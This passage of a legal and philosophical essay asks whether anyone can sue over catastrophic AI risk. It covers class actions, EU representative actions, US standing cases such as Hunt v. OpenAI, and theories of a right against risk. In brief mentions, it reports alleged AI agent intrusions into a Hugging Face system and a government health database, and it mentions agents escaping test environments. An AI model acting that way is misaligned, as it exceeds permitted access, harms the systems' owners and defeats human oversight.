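The largest payout so far came in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on the authors' books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. He then certified a class of copyright owners, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Alsup gave the settlement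 preliminary approval that September.

Without a class, few authors would have sued over one title. Together they were a serious threat, because American copyright law allows a court to award between $750 and $150,000 per work for deliberate copying, even if the author cannot prove financial loss. At the top of that range, damages for 500,000 works would have cost Anthropic $75 billion. The company had good reason to settle even if it expected a jury to award far less.

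Judge Alsup also wanted a definite list of the works covered. To be listed, a book needed a standard identifying number and a copyright registered in time. Owners of unregistered books got nothing from the settlement, although Anthropic may have copied their books from the same websites. A class action can pay half a million claims at once, but only if there is a claim for each book on the list.

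### When only the group can prove a harm

The 700 older applicants raise a harder problem, because nobody can say which 200 of them lost out. One solution is to calculate the group's total loss and divide the compensation equally, so that each of the 700 would receive two-sevenths of what a lost recommendation is worth. The 500 who would have missed out anyway would be compensated for a loss they didn't suffer, and the 200 would get too little. But the company would pay for exactly the harm it did, which matters if the purpose is to make companies test their tools.

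American courts are wary of this approach. In *Dukes* the Supreme Court also rejected what it called "Trial by Formula", in which a court calculates back pay for a sample of workers and applies the result to everyone else. But in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) it accepted averages drawn from a sample of workers, because each class member could have used the same averages in an individual lawsuit. An injunction avoids the problem, since a judge can order Workday to fix a tool without knowing whom it harmed.

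In other cases no member of a group may have a valid claim alone. Suppose a company earns a lot of money from an image generator trained on a billion pictures. Any one photographer's pictures probably made no measurable difference to its revenue, so she would struggle to show that the company had profited at her expense. All the photographers together could argue that their work accounts for much of the product's value. A court or a statute could require the company to pay into a fund, to be divided by a rough rule such as the number of pictures each person contributed.

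Each photographer owns something that the company took, so there is a sensible way to decide who gets a share. Like the photographers' losses, societal harm is large in total and almost invisible in any one life, but nobody owns a share of a fair election in that sense.

### The European route

European law offers two main ways to sue on behalf of a group. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can ask a nonprofit to act for her. EU countries may also let nonprofits act without being asked, but not to claim compensation. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers when a company breaks one of a list of EU laws. Article 110 of the AI Act added the AI Act to that list.

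An organisation that only wants an injunction does not have to show that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless, and no consumer has to sign up. In 2022 the CJEU accepted that national law could let a German consumer federation sue Meta over its handling of personal data without naming any affected user.

Compensation is harder to get. Consumers must explicitly or tacitly agree to have the organisation represent them, and the court must be able to identify or at least describe them. Germany uses a register of claimants. In France people join after the court has found the company liable, while Dutch law includes people in the Netherlands unless they opt out.

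Critics argue that this leaves out some of the people whom AI systems affect most. A system can use patterns learned from strangers' data to sort people into groups they don't know about, such as tenants likely to fall behind with the rent. The GDPR gives its remedies to "data subjects", meaning people who can be identified from the data, so no one can claim for a group that exists only as an anonymous pattern. The Directive covers consumers, and someone scored by an employer or a benefits office is not usually acting as a consumer. The AI Act requires companies to consider risks to vulnerable groups but has no compensation scheme of its own for them. Better procedures would close only part of this gap, because they would not help people whom no existing rule protects. The gap narrows once a landlord uses the pattern to refuse a particular tenant, because she is then identifiable and can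 complain.

For risks with no victim, injunctions are more relevant than compensation. The Directive covers breaches that may harm consumers' collective interests, so an approved organisation can seek an injunction before anyone suffers a loss. In theory, such an organisation could ask a court to order a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) to carry out safety testing that the AI Act requires. The organisation would have to find out about the breach and connect it to consumers' interests, and a national court might prefer to leave the matter to the European Commission, which supervises these models. This use of the Directive seems to be untested, but it comes closer to covering catastrophic risk than anything individual Europeans can do with their own rights.

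### Why adding up risks does not make a claim

A class seeking damages is essentially a group of people who each hold a claim, even if not all of them have been identified yet. The Supreme Court confirmed this for federal courts in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), holding that every class member must have suffered a concrete harm to recover damages.

Ten million people who each lose five dollars can sue together as a class. The project described earlier, which will probably kill nobody but might kill eight million people, also spreads its risk thinly, over everyone alive, but that does not mean a large enough class could sue over it.

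The dangerous project differs from these cases because nobody has lost anything yet, and most likely nobody ever will. The ten million people have each already lost five dollars, and the biased hiring tool has already denied 200 people a recommendation, though we don't know which ones. Statistics can make up for not knowing who the victims are, but they cannot show that a harm has occurred when it has not. A class action doesn't solve this problem, because grouping eight billion people who have no claim does not create one.

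Judge Lin did not ask whether Mobley's fellow applicants would have got the jobs, because competing on unequal terms was enough of an injury. Her ruling shows that courts can treat a lost chance as an injury in itself, which gives some force to the argument that exposure to a possible catastrophe should count too. But Workday's tools had allegedly already scored these applicants, and courts had recognised unequal competition as an injury for decades. People exposed to a small risk of a future disaster would be asking a court to recognise a much newer kind of injury, and they could not point to any moment when the developer had dealt with them in particular.

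### A class action against slowing down

People can also use class actions to challenge efforts to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate in slowing their progress so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They say the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

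Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety but call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. Their position is coherent but odd, because the loss they claim is that their chatbots will improve too slowly.

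The suit has some basis in competition law. The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks joint safety tests and sharing information about threats are lawful, but that an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. Two former senior antitrust officials, Álvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, say the companies need no exemption to work together on safety. Much will depend on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement and, if so, on what the companies agreed to do.

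The case is at an early stage, and no court has certified the class or ruled on whether the alleged agreement was illegal. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, that SpaceXAI had tried to split off its part of the case and invoked arbitration, which the subscribers opposed. In November a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

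The subscribers may find it hard to prove their loss. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, Judge Lin dismissed claims by consumers who said Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would have been available without those agreements. Subscribers would also need evidence of how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the alleged agreement.

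Still, they have a monthly bill and a contract with a company that can identify them, so they can at least ask a court to hear them. Someone who thinks a slowdown would make her safer has no comparable claim. She can ask the judge for permission to file a brief, but otherwise she must rely on the companies to defend the slowdown, and their easiest defence may be to deny agreeing to one.

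## Why do United States federal courts dismiss suits over a future AI catastrophe?

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii who feared an AI catastrophe, sued OpenAI in May 2025. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he describes himself as "at the end of my rope" after two years of working with state legislators on AI safety bills that died soon after their introduction. A federal court dismissed his suit that September, for reasons that would defeat almost any suit over a disaster that has not happened.

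### Hunt v. OpenAI

Hunt, who represented himself, made five claims against OpenAI. He alleged that the company had created a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public), designed its products defectively, designed them negligently, failed to warn people about them, and violated Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which protects the state's natural resources. He asked the court for what he called a pause, which would bar OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show that it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. One condition was that OpenAI restore its promise, which he said it had abandoned, to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

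Judge Jill Otake's order, which Midpage reproduces, deals mostly with standing, and she never decided whether OpenAI was behaving dangerously. To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff must show the personal injury described earlier (injury in fact), trace it to the defendant, and show that the remedy requested would probably redress it (redressability).

Judge Otake highlighted the tentative wording in Hunt's complaint, which said that professional jobs "could" disappear, AI systems "may" misrepresent the Hawaiian language, and advanced models had the "potential" to worsen inequality. She concluded that these alleged injuries were speculative, and that harms to an economy or a culture were in any case too vague to count as concrete.

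Judge Otake also found that Hunt had not shown how AI would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. Hunt replied that he had expertise in AI safety and a record of advocacy, and that Hawaii's Supreme Court accepts plaintiffs on that basis. She answered that federal courts apply a stricter test that requires even experts to have a personal stake.

On redressability, OpenAI pointed out that its competitors would still operate in Hawaii. Judge Otake agreed that Hunt had not explained how stopping one company would solve the problem. An order confined to Hawaii would have done even less to reduce the gravest risks, because a virus made in Ohio with a chatbot's help could still reach Honolulu.

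OpenAI also argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Judge Otake did not rule on this argument, so a plaintiff with a stronger claim of injury might still have to answer it.

The judge rejected the public trust claim for good, because that doctrine binds the state and not private companies, but she let Hunt rewrite his other claims. He filed an amended complaint and again asked for an injunction, and on 9 October she ordered OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). A week later, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reported OpenAI's reply that possible future harms still did not count as injuries and that barring the company from Hawaii would not cure them. No ruling on the amended complaint seems to have been reported since.

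Judge Otake cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

*Cousart* is a weaker precedent than that line suggests. The plaintiffs made a fairly ordinary privacy claim, that OpenAI and Microsoft had trained their systems on stolen personal data, and surrounded it with warnings about AI and humanity. According to *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* (Brittain, 2024), the complaint ran to 204 pages and Chhabria's ruling to two. He complained that the "unnecessary and distracting allegations" made it nearly impossible to judge the legal claims, and he let the plaintiffs try again. He objected mostly to how badly the complaint was written, though he plainly thought such warnings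 did not belong in a complaint.

### Where the rules come from

Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court derives the standing test from those words, and the usual statement of the test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A conservation group had challenged a rule that excused federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects abroad. Two of its members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of endangered animals and hoped to go back. The Court held that hoping to return "some day" did not make their injury imminent. Justice Kennedy conceded that requiring a plane ticket might seem trivial, but he still thought the two women needed something of the kind.

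*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made it harder to sue over a feared future harm. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who spoke to people overseas thought the government would listen in under a new surveillance law. A lower court let them sue because it found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of this. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

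In Clapper v. Amnesty International USA, the Supreme Court majority listed five things that would have to happen before the surveillance law harmed the plaintiffs. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law instead of its other powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting something, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. If each step had an 80% chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time. Harm from an AI-assisted engineered pandemic also depends on a series of events, most of them far less likely than that. A company must train a capable enough model, a user must get past its safeguards, and the virus must work, spread and reach the plaintiff.

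Some of the *Clapper* plaintiffs had paid for flights to talk to their contacts in person. The Court said people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a speculative harm. By the same reasoning, someone who stockpiles masks because she fears an AI-assisted pandemic cannot sue OpenAI for the cost.

The test also has a softer version, which requires only a "substantial risk" of harm. The *Clapper* majority acknowledged in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted such a risk as enough, and in 2014 the Court treated either version as sufficient. Judge Otake quoted only the stricter version, but Hunt would probably have failed both.

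Even plaintiffs with a much more definite grievance than Hunt's have failed the softer test. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which could name the property OpenAI had used, sued the company for removing details such as authors' names from their articles before training on them. Judge Colleen McMahon, in New York, held that the removal alone injured nobody if OpenAI did not then distribute the articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024). The sites had also not shown the substantial risk of ChatGPT reproducing their work that they needed for an injunction. The judge reasoned that OpenAI's training data was so vast that ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat any one article, according to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024).

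Judge McMahon's reasoning resembles that of *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court case in which most class members lacked standing because they had suffered no concrete harm. TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly marked the 8,185 class members as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent the false alert to lenders or other businesses in 1,853 cases, and those people had standing. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone during the period at issue. The Court compared these unsent alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a drawer.

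More than three-quarters of the class in *TransUnion* got nothing, although the company had been equally careless with every member. The Court said that a risk of future harm does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, but that a person may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Somebody worried about an AI catastrophe mostly wants an injunction anyway, but she still has to show that the risk is imminent enough.

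*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) best explains the Court's attitude. Doctors who opposed abortion sued over the Food and Drug Administration's decision to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. They did not prescribe the drug themselves, and a unanimous Court found the harms they predicted for themselves too remote. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that standing keeps federal courts from serving "concerned bystanders". The doctors also argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. Kavanaugh replied that this did not give them standing, because the Constitution leaves some disputes to politics.

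This seems to me the hardest point for anyone worried about harms without a claimant.

The Supreme Court regards the lack of any possible plaintiff as an ordinary result of the separation of powers, though some see it as a flaw in the system.

Courts apply the same rule to other plaintiffs, including the federal government. In April 2026 another judge in the same Honolulu court, Helen Gillmor, dismissed the government's suit to stop Hawaii from suing oil companies over climate change. She wrote that predicting how an unfiled lawsuit might hurt the government "is not a concrete injury-in-fact", as quoted in Reuters' *US Judge Rejects Trump Admin Bid to Block Hawaii Climate Lawsuit* (2026).

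### Would the incidents of 2026 change the result?

Hunt offered only predictions. A plaintiff today could point to the Hugging Face intrusion and the other incidents alleged in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico. Four nonprofits filed that complaint in a California state court, where Article III does not apply.

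These events make the danger less speculative, but a federal judge would still ask whether it threatens the particular plaintiff. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked a motorist unconscious during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court let him seek damages but refused to consider an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that officers would probably choke him again. Hugging Face would have to answer a similar question if it asked a federal court to restrain OpenAI's testing. A hospital that no agent has attacked would have a weaker case, unless attacks became so common that it could show it would probably be attacked too.

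### When federal courts have accepted small or shared risks

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the state could sue even though regulating American cars could only slow global warming, not stop it, while other countries kept emitting. Justice Stevens wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real".

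Hunt relied on this case to argue that a court can usefully restrain one major contributor to a problem. Judge Otake distinguished it because Congress had given people a right to challenge the EPA's decision, and the Supreme Court relaxes its usual requirements of immediacy and redress for anyone who has such a procedural right. In an example from *Lujan*, someone who lives next to the site of a planned dam can sue if the agency skips the environmental study that the law requires, even though the dam may be years away and the agency might still build it after doing the study.

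Hunt had no equivalent statute. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) proposes something similar for algorithms. Companies would study and report on the effects of their systems, and the public would have a right to see those reports and challenge them in court, as people already can with environmental assessments. The paper gives the example of Robert Williams, whom the Detroit police wrongly arrested. He could demand changes to how police used facial recognition because he had personally suffered from it, while other people exposed to the same biased data could not.

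Such a right could cover a frontier developer's safety tests. But a plaintiff would still need a concrete interest of her own, and under *Lujan* Congress cannot waive that requirement, even by authorising citizen suits, in which private persons enforce a public duty. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the state was losing its own coastline to the sea, and the Court gave it extra latitude because it was a state. A dam threatens the people who live near it more than it threatens others, but the threat of an engineered pandemic is not concentrated on any such group.

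A plaintiff can sometimes sue over a harm that everyone shares. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information about a lobbying group's finances, although every other voter lacked the same information, because a widely shared harm can still be concrete. Death is likewise a personal injury even if many other people die. Judge Otake's objection that Hunt was no worse off than his neighbours is therefore strong against his claims about Hawaii's culture and economy, which are societal harms, but weaker when applied to the risk that a catastrophe would kill him. For catastrophic risk, the stronger objection is that the injury is not imminent.

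The most generous decision on that point is probably *NRDC v. EPA*, from the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, in 2006. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had challenged a rule allowing continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. The estimates before the court put each person's lifetime risk of a nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at somewhere between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would get cancer, and they accepted that the group had standing. The same judges had first ruled the other way and changed their minds on rehearing. (The group then lost on the merits.)

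The imaginary project described earlier, with a one in a thousand chance of killing eight million people, gives each person a one in a million risk of death. That is only five times smaller than the lower estimate in the pesticide case, and death is much worse than a treatable cancer. But the risks behave differently when you add them up:

| | Pesticide rule | Dangerous AI project |
|---|---|---|
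| Risk to each person | 1 in 200,000, of skin cancer | 1 in 1,000,000, of death |
| Average number of victims among 500,000 members | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one victim among them | About 92% | About 0.1% |
| Number of victims if things go badly | A few | About 500 |

Members' cancer risks from the pesticide were largely independent, so at least one member was almost certain to fall ill. A court could accept their claim because, as with Workday's older applicants, there was almost certainly a victim, even if nobody could yet name that person. The AI project exposes every member to the same event, with a 999 in 1,000 chance that no member is hurt and a 1 in 1,000 chance that about 500 die.

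Later decisions have narrowed the pesticide ruling too. In 2007, the same appeals court held that a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to assume that a change in forest policy would affect some of the Sierra Club's more than 700,000 members, and required the club to name an affected member.

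### Multiplying probability by size

The law professor Jonathan Nash argued in *Standing's Expected Value* (2013) that courts look too much at how likely a harm is and too little at how bad it would be. He would multiply the two, so that a small chance of a very large loss could count as an injury. Suppose a life is worth $10 million, which is close to the figure that American agencies use when they weigh the costs of safety rules. The method then gives these results for a world of eight billion people:

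| Chance of the catastrophe | Deaths | Each person's risk of death | Each person's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1 in 1 million | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 800 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 cent |

Federal courts hear suits over losses of five dollars, and the Supreme Court has said that even a small loss of money is ordinarily an injury. Under Nash's approach, it would be odd to turn away someone with an expected loss of $1,000. The same multiplication helps with redressability. If five companies each contributed a fifth of the risk in the first row, an order stopping one of them would be worth $2 to each person, provided its customers and researchers did not move to the other four.

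The last row shows that the rule would not let people sue over a far-fetched scenario just because the disaster would be large. A plaintiff can lose only her own life, so other people's deaths matter to her claim only because they make her more likely to be among the dead. The rule therefore also understates what is at stake. The expected loss in the first row is $80 billion worldwide. A regulator could weigh all of it against the cost of a precaution, but no plaintiff could claim more than her own $10.

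One objection to hearing these suits is that everybody would have standing. About 340 million Americans could each bring the same case, and if one judge refused to stop a training run, somebody else could ask another judge. Courts could limit this by requiring a minimum expected loss, though any figure would be arbitrary.

The rule would also allow suits to prevent a slowdown in AI. If AI might lead to a cure for cancer, a patient could multiply the chance of a cure by the value of her life and sue over that expected loss, which might well be larger than that of the person who fears a pandemic. Judges would then have to weigh one group's hopes against another's fears, which is what OpenAI meant by a political question.

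A more practical difficulty is estimating the probability of harm. In the pesticide case, scientists could estimate how much ozone the chemical would destroy and how many cancers would follow, and the two sides' figures differed by less than a factor of two. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. One expert might honestly put the probability at one in ten and another at one in a million, which changes the expected loss by a factor of 100,000. A judge would have to choose between those estimates before hearing any evidence about what the company had done.

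This last objection is probably the strongest, but better evidence would weaken it. Test results on what a model can do in biology, or a record of how often agents escape their test environments, would narrow the range. Even then, a trial judge could not adopt Nash's rule unless the Supreme Court overruled *Clapper*, which held that a reasonable likelihood of harm is not enough for standing. A plaintiff with standing would still have to show that the company had broken some law.

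### Which AI harms reach federal judges?

In *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu, Hutson and their colleagues at the University of Washington tried to measure which AI disputes federal courts do hear. In April 2026 they searched the government's public archive of federal court opinions for documents that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. They read the 727 they found and discarded 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. They developed categories by reading several batches of ten cases together, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest. Two people checked 50 of its classifications and agreed closely with them.

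| Subject of the dispute | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in the court process itself, such as AI-written filings | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Negligent or intentional harm | 38 |
| Discrimination and bias | 22 |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 |
| Total | 559 |

The largest group of opinions concerns litigants and lawyers who used AI badly. Of the remaining 342, nearly two-thirds concern intellectual property or consumer protection, where a plaintiff can usually point to a patent, a book or a misleading statement. Yu and Hutson's initial list of policy problems included safety and certification, but they found no litigation in that category. Hunt had asked for something quite close to safety certification, so the search may have missed his case or the researchers may have filed it under another heading, but such suits are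 very rare either way.

Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The database contained 261 incidents classed as failures or limitations of AI systems and 84 involving disinformation, surveillance or influence on a large scale. Neither class had a clear counterpart among the opinions. At most two incidents matched the 135 opinions on intellectual property. They attribute part of the gap to the requirement of concrete injury, which excludes suits over risks and near-misses that have not yet harmed an identifiable plaintiff.

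The comparison is rough because one incident can produce several opinions or none, many disputes settle before a judge writes anything, and the search excluded state courts. The search could also have missed cases in which the judge wrote "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of the 261 system failures were not near-catastrophes, so their absence from the courts is weak evidence of how judges would treat a near-catastrophe.

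Standing cannot explain the whole gap either. The database had 147 incidents of discrimination or unequal performance across groups, compared with 22 court opinions on discrimination. Many of the people in those incidents presumably suffered a concrete and personal injury, so a federal court could have heard their cases. More likely obstacles were the cost of a lawsuit, an arbitration clause, or not knowing that software was involved.

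## Does anyone have a right not to be put at risk of a catastrophe?

Tamlyn Hunt lost because OpenAI had not yet injured him, but it is possible to wrong people without injuring them. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger's head from behind and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never notices. Nearly everyone would say he wronged her, but it is hard to explain why. If the explanation also applies to a company that takes a small chance of killing millions of people, those people already have a grievance, whether or not any court will hear it.

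### Driving and Russian roulette

Robert Nozick described the difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and Judith Jarvis Thomson took it up in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). If people have a right against every risk, nobody may drive, because any journey might kill a pedestrian. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which would also be forbidden because there is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster will start a fire and kill a neighbour. But if people have a right only against harm, the man in the park did not violate any of the woman's rights.

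The obvious solution is a right against high risks only, but Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could say how high. Stealing a penny violates its owner's rights although the loss is trivial, so a trivial chance of a serious harm may violate rights too. He considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity, as Nash later did for standing, and setting a limit on the result. But if a life is worth $10 million, a 1 in 100 million chance of death is an expected loss of ten cents. A limit low enough to forbid stealing a penny would also forbid risks that small, which are common in ordinary life.

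A cutoff works especially badly for catastrophes. The imaginary project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight million people gives everyone alive a 1 in a million chance of dying. If the cutoff were 1 in 100,000, the project would violate nobody's rights, despite an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. But if the developers drew the eight million names in advance and published the list, each person on it would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and the project would violate eight million people's rights. The danger is the same in both cases, and it would be strange if a company could avoid wronging anyone by not knowing whom it might kill.

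Besides the cutoff, *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers the reply that people may sometimes impose risks but owe compensation when they do. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend a theory of this kind by the philosopher David McCarthy, which makes people liable for the risks they impose. The project's developer might then owe everyone alive about $10, even if nothing went wrong. This leaves open whether $10 is enough for someone who never agreed to the exchange.

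### Is being at risk a harm?

Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, starts with a driver who speeds down a street where children are playing, a surgeon who operates drunk and a pilot who flies without enough sleep. Finkelstein argues that they harm people even if nobody gets hurt, because everyone has an interest in not being in danger as well as in not being injured. On this view, the pilot sets back the passengers' interest in not being in danger even if the plane lands safely.

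Stephen Perry disagrees. Suppose a chemical gives one in every thousand people exposed to it a fatal disease. As a student journal, *Lex Loci 2013* (2013), presents Perry's argument, if earlier events fix later ones, someone with full information could tell which person the chemical will kill and which 999 it will not affect. That person suffers a terrible harm, the others suffer none, and the "risk" only reflects our not knowing who is who. Finkelstein replies that this works only if bad outcomes are the sole kind of harm, which is the point in dispute.

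Perry's objection is harder to answer for AI than for the chemical. The one in a thousand figure for the chemical comes from counting cases, but the same figure for an AI catastrophe is only somebody's degree of confidence. It is odd to say that a company has harmed a woman in Lisbon because an expert in London has become more worried. Most philosophers seem to agree with Perry that risk is not a harm. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, calls this the dominant view but argues that a risk can harm people who don't want it.

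John Oberdiek explains the wrong differently. He argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that imposing a risk on someone affects her autonomy, her ability to shape her own life by choosing among acceptable options. If someone lays traps in a field, you have fewer safe ways to cross it, even if you never go there or find out about the traps. In a review for Jotwell (2013), Anthony Sebok objects that a risk "limits" someone's options only metaphorically. After the trigger clicked, the woman in the park could still do everything she could do before.

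On Oberdiek's account, imposing a catastrophic risk should be an unusually serious wrong, because people can't escape a pandemic the way they can walk around a dangerous field or move away from a badly run factory. But a one in a million chance of death changes almost nobody's plans to have children or take out a mortgage.

Oberdiek also judges a risk by the evidence available when someone takes it, whereas Thomson held that what people may do depends on the facts, including facts they can't know. If Thomson is right, the empty chamber is a good defence for the man in the park. An AI company that released a dangerous model could likewise say that the release was permissible because no disaster followed. Oberdiek's view seems better here, since people have to decide what to do before they know how it turns out.

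A right not to be put at risk may not depend on risk being a harm. Joseph Bowen denies that risk is a harm but thinks that people can have their rights violated without being harmed. The law already accepts this in places. A landowner can sue a trespasser who did no damage, and the police can prosecute a drunk driver who got home safely. Bowen points out that such cases are awkward for the popular theory that rights exist to protect people's wellbeing, because it is unclear what the right was protecting if the victim is no worse off.

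A right not to be put at risk would still need exceptions. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people may impose risks on each other if the risks are roughly mutual, as they are among careful drivers. A company that trains a frontier model imposes risks on people who pose no comparable risk to it. Its defenders could reply that those people may also benefit from better medicines, though they were never asked to consent to the risk.

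### People who do not exist yet

A right of this kind is also hard to apply to people who are not yet born, because of what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Derek Parfit set it out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a community chooses an energy policy that makes life slightly better for a few centuries but leaves nuclear waste where earthquakes will eventually occur. Long afterwards, an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people get a disease that kills them at about forty.

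The community seems to have wronged the victims. But its policy also affected where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, so after several centuries no one alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the victims' lives were worth living, the policy did not make them worse off. Parfit still thought the choice was wrong, and concluded that we can't explain every wrong by finding a person with a complaint.

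The problem matters little for an AI catastrophe in the next few years, because most of the people it would kill are already alive. It matters more for damage that builds up over generations, and most of all for human extinction. People who never come to exist cannot complain, yet some people who worry about extinction think the loss of future generations would be the worst thing about it. No rule about who may sue could turn this loss into someone's claim, although a government could take it into account.

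### How close must a nuclear danger be?

In 1995 France announced it would resume nuclear weapons tests in the Pacific. Residents of French Polynesia complained under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that lets individuals take governments to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Tauira v. France*, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the court, rejected theirs. It said that the dangers inherent in nuclear energy were not enough, because many human activities create risks. The residents had to make a detailed and arguable case that the authorities had taken too few precautions, and that this made harm to them probable enough to count as a violation. The Commission accepted that a risk could violate someone's rights before any harm occurred, but held that these residents had not shown that the risk to them was large enough.

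The court required more in *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997). People who lived within about five kilometres of the Mühleberg nuclear plant had objected when the Swiss government extended its licence. In Strasbourg, they argued only that a Swiss court should have been able to review that decision, not that the plant should close. The judges held, by twelve votes to eight, that the residents had no right to such a review because they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent".

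The residents therefore had to prove that the danger was imminent before any court would examine whether the plant was safe. Judge Pettiti, who dissented, asked whether people had to be irradiated before they could go to court. In *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), residents near another Swiss plant, Beznau, brought an expert report on its defects and failed the same test. The majority thought the residents were really objecting to nuclear power itself, and that this was a matter for Swiss voters.

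If people living five kilometres from a reactor could not show a specific and imminent danger, someone who fears an engineered pandemic, which has no particular place or date, has very little chance of showing one.

### Suing to prevent the end of the world

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator near Geneva run by CERN, the European nuclear research organisation. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. In a safety report for CERN, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) examined this and other scenarios and found no risk. One reason was that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without ill effects.

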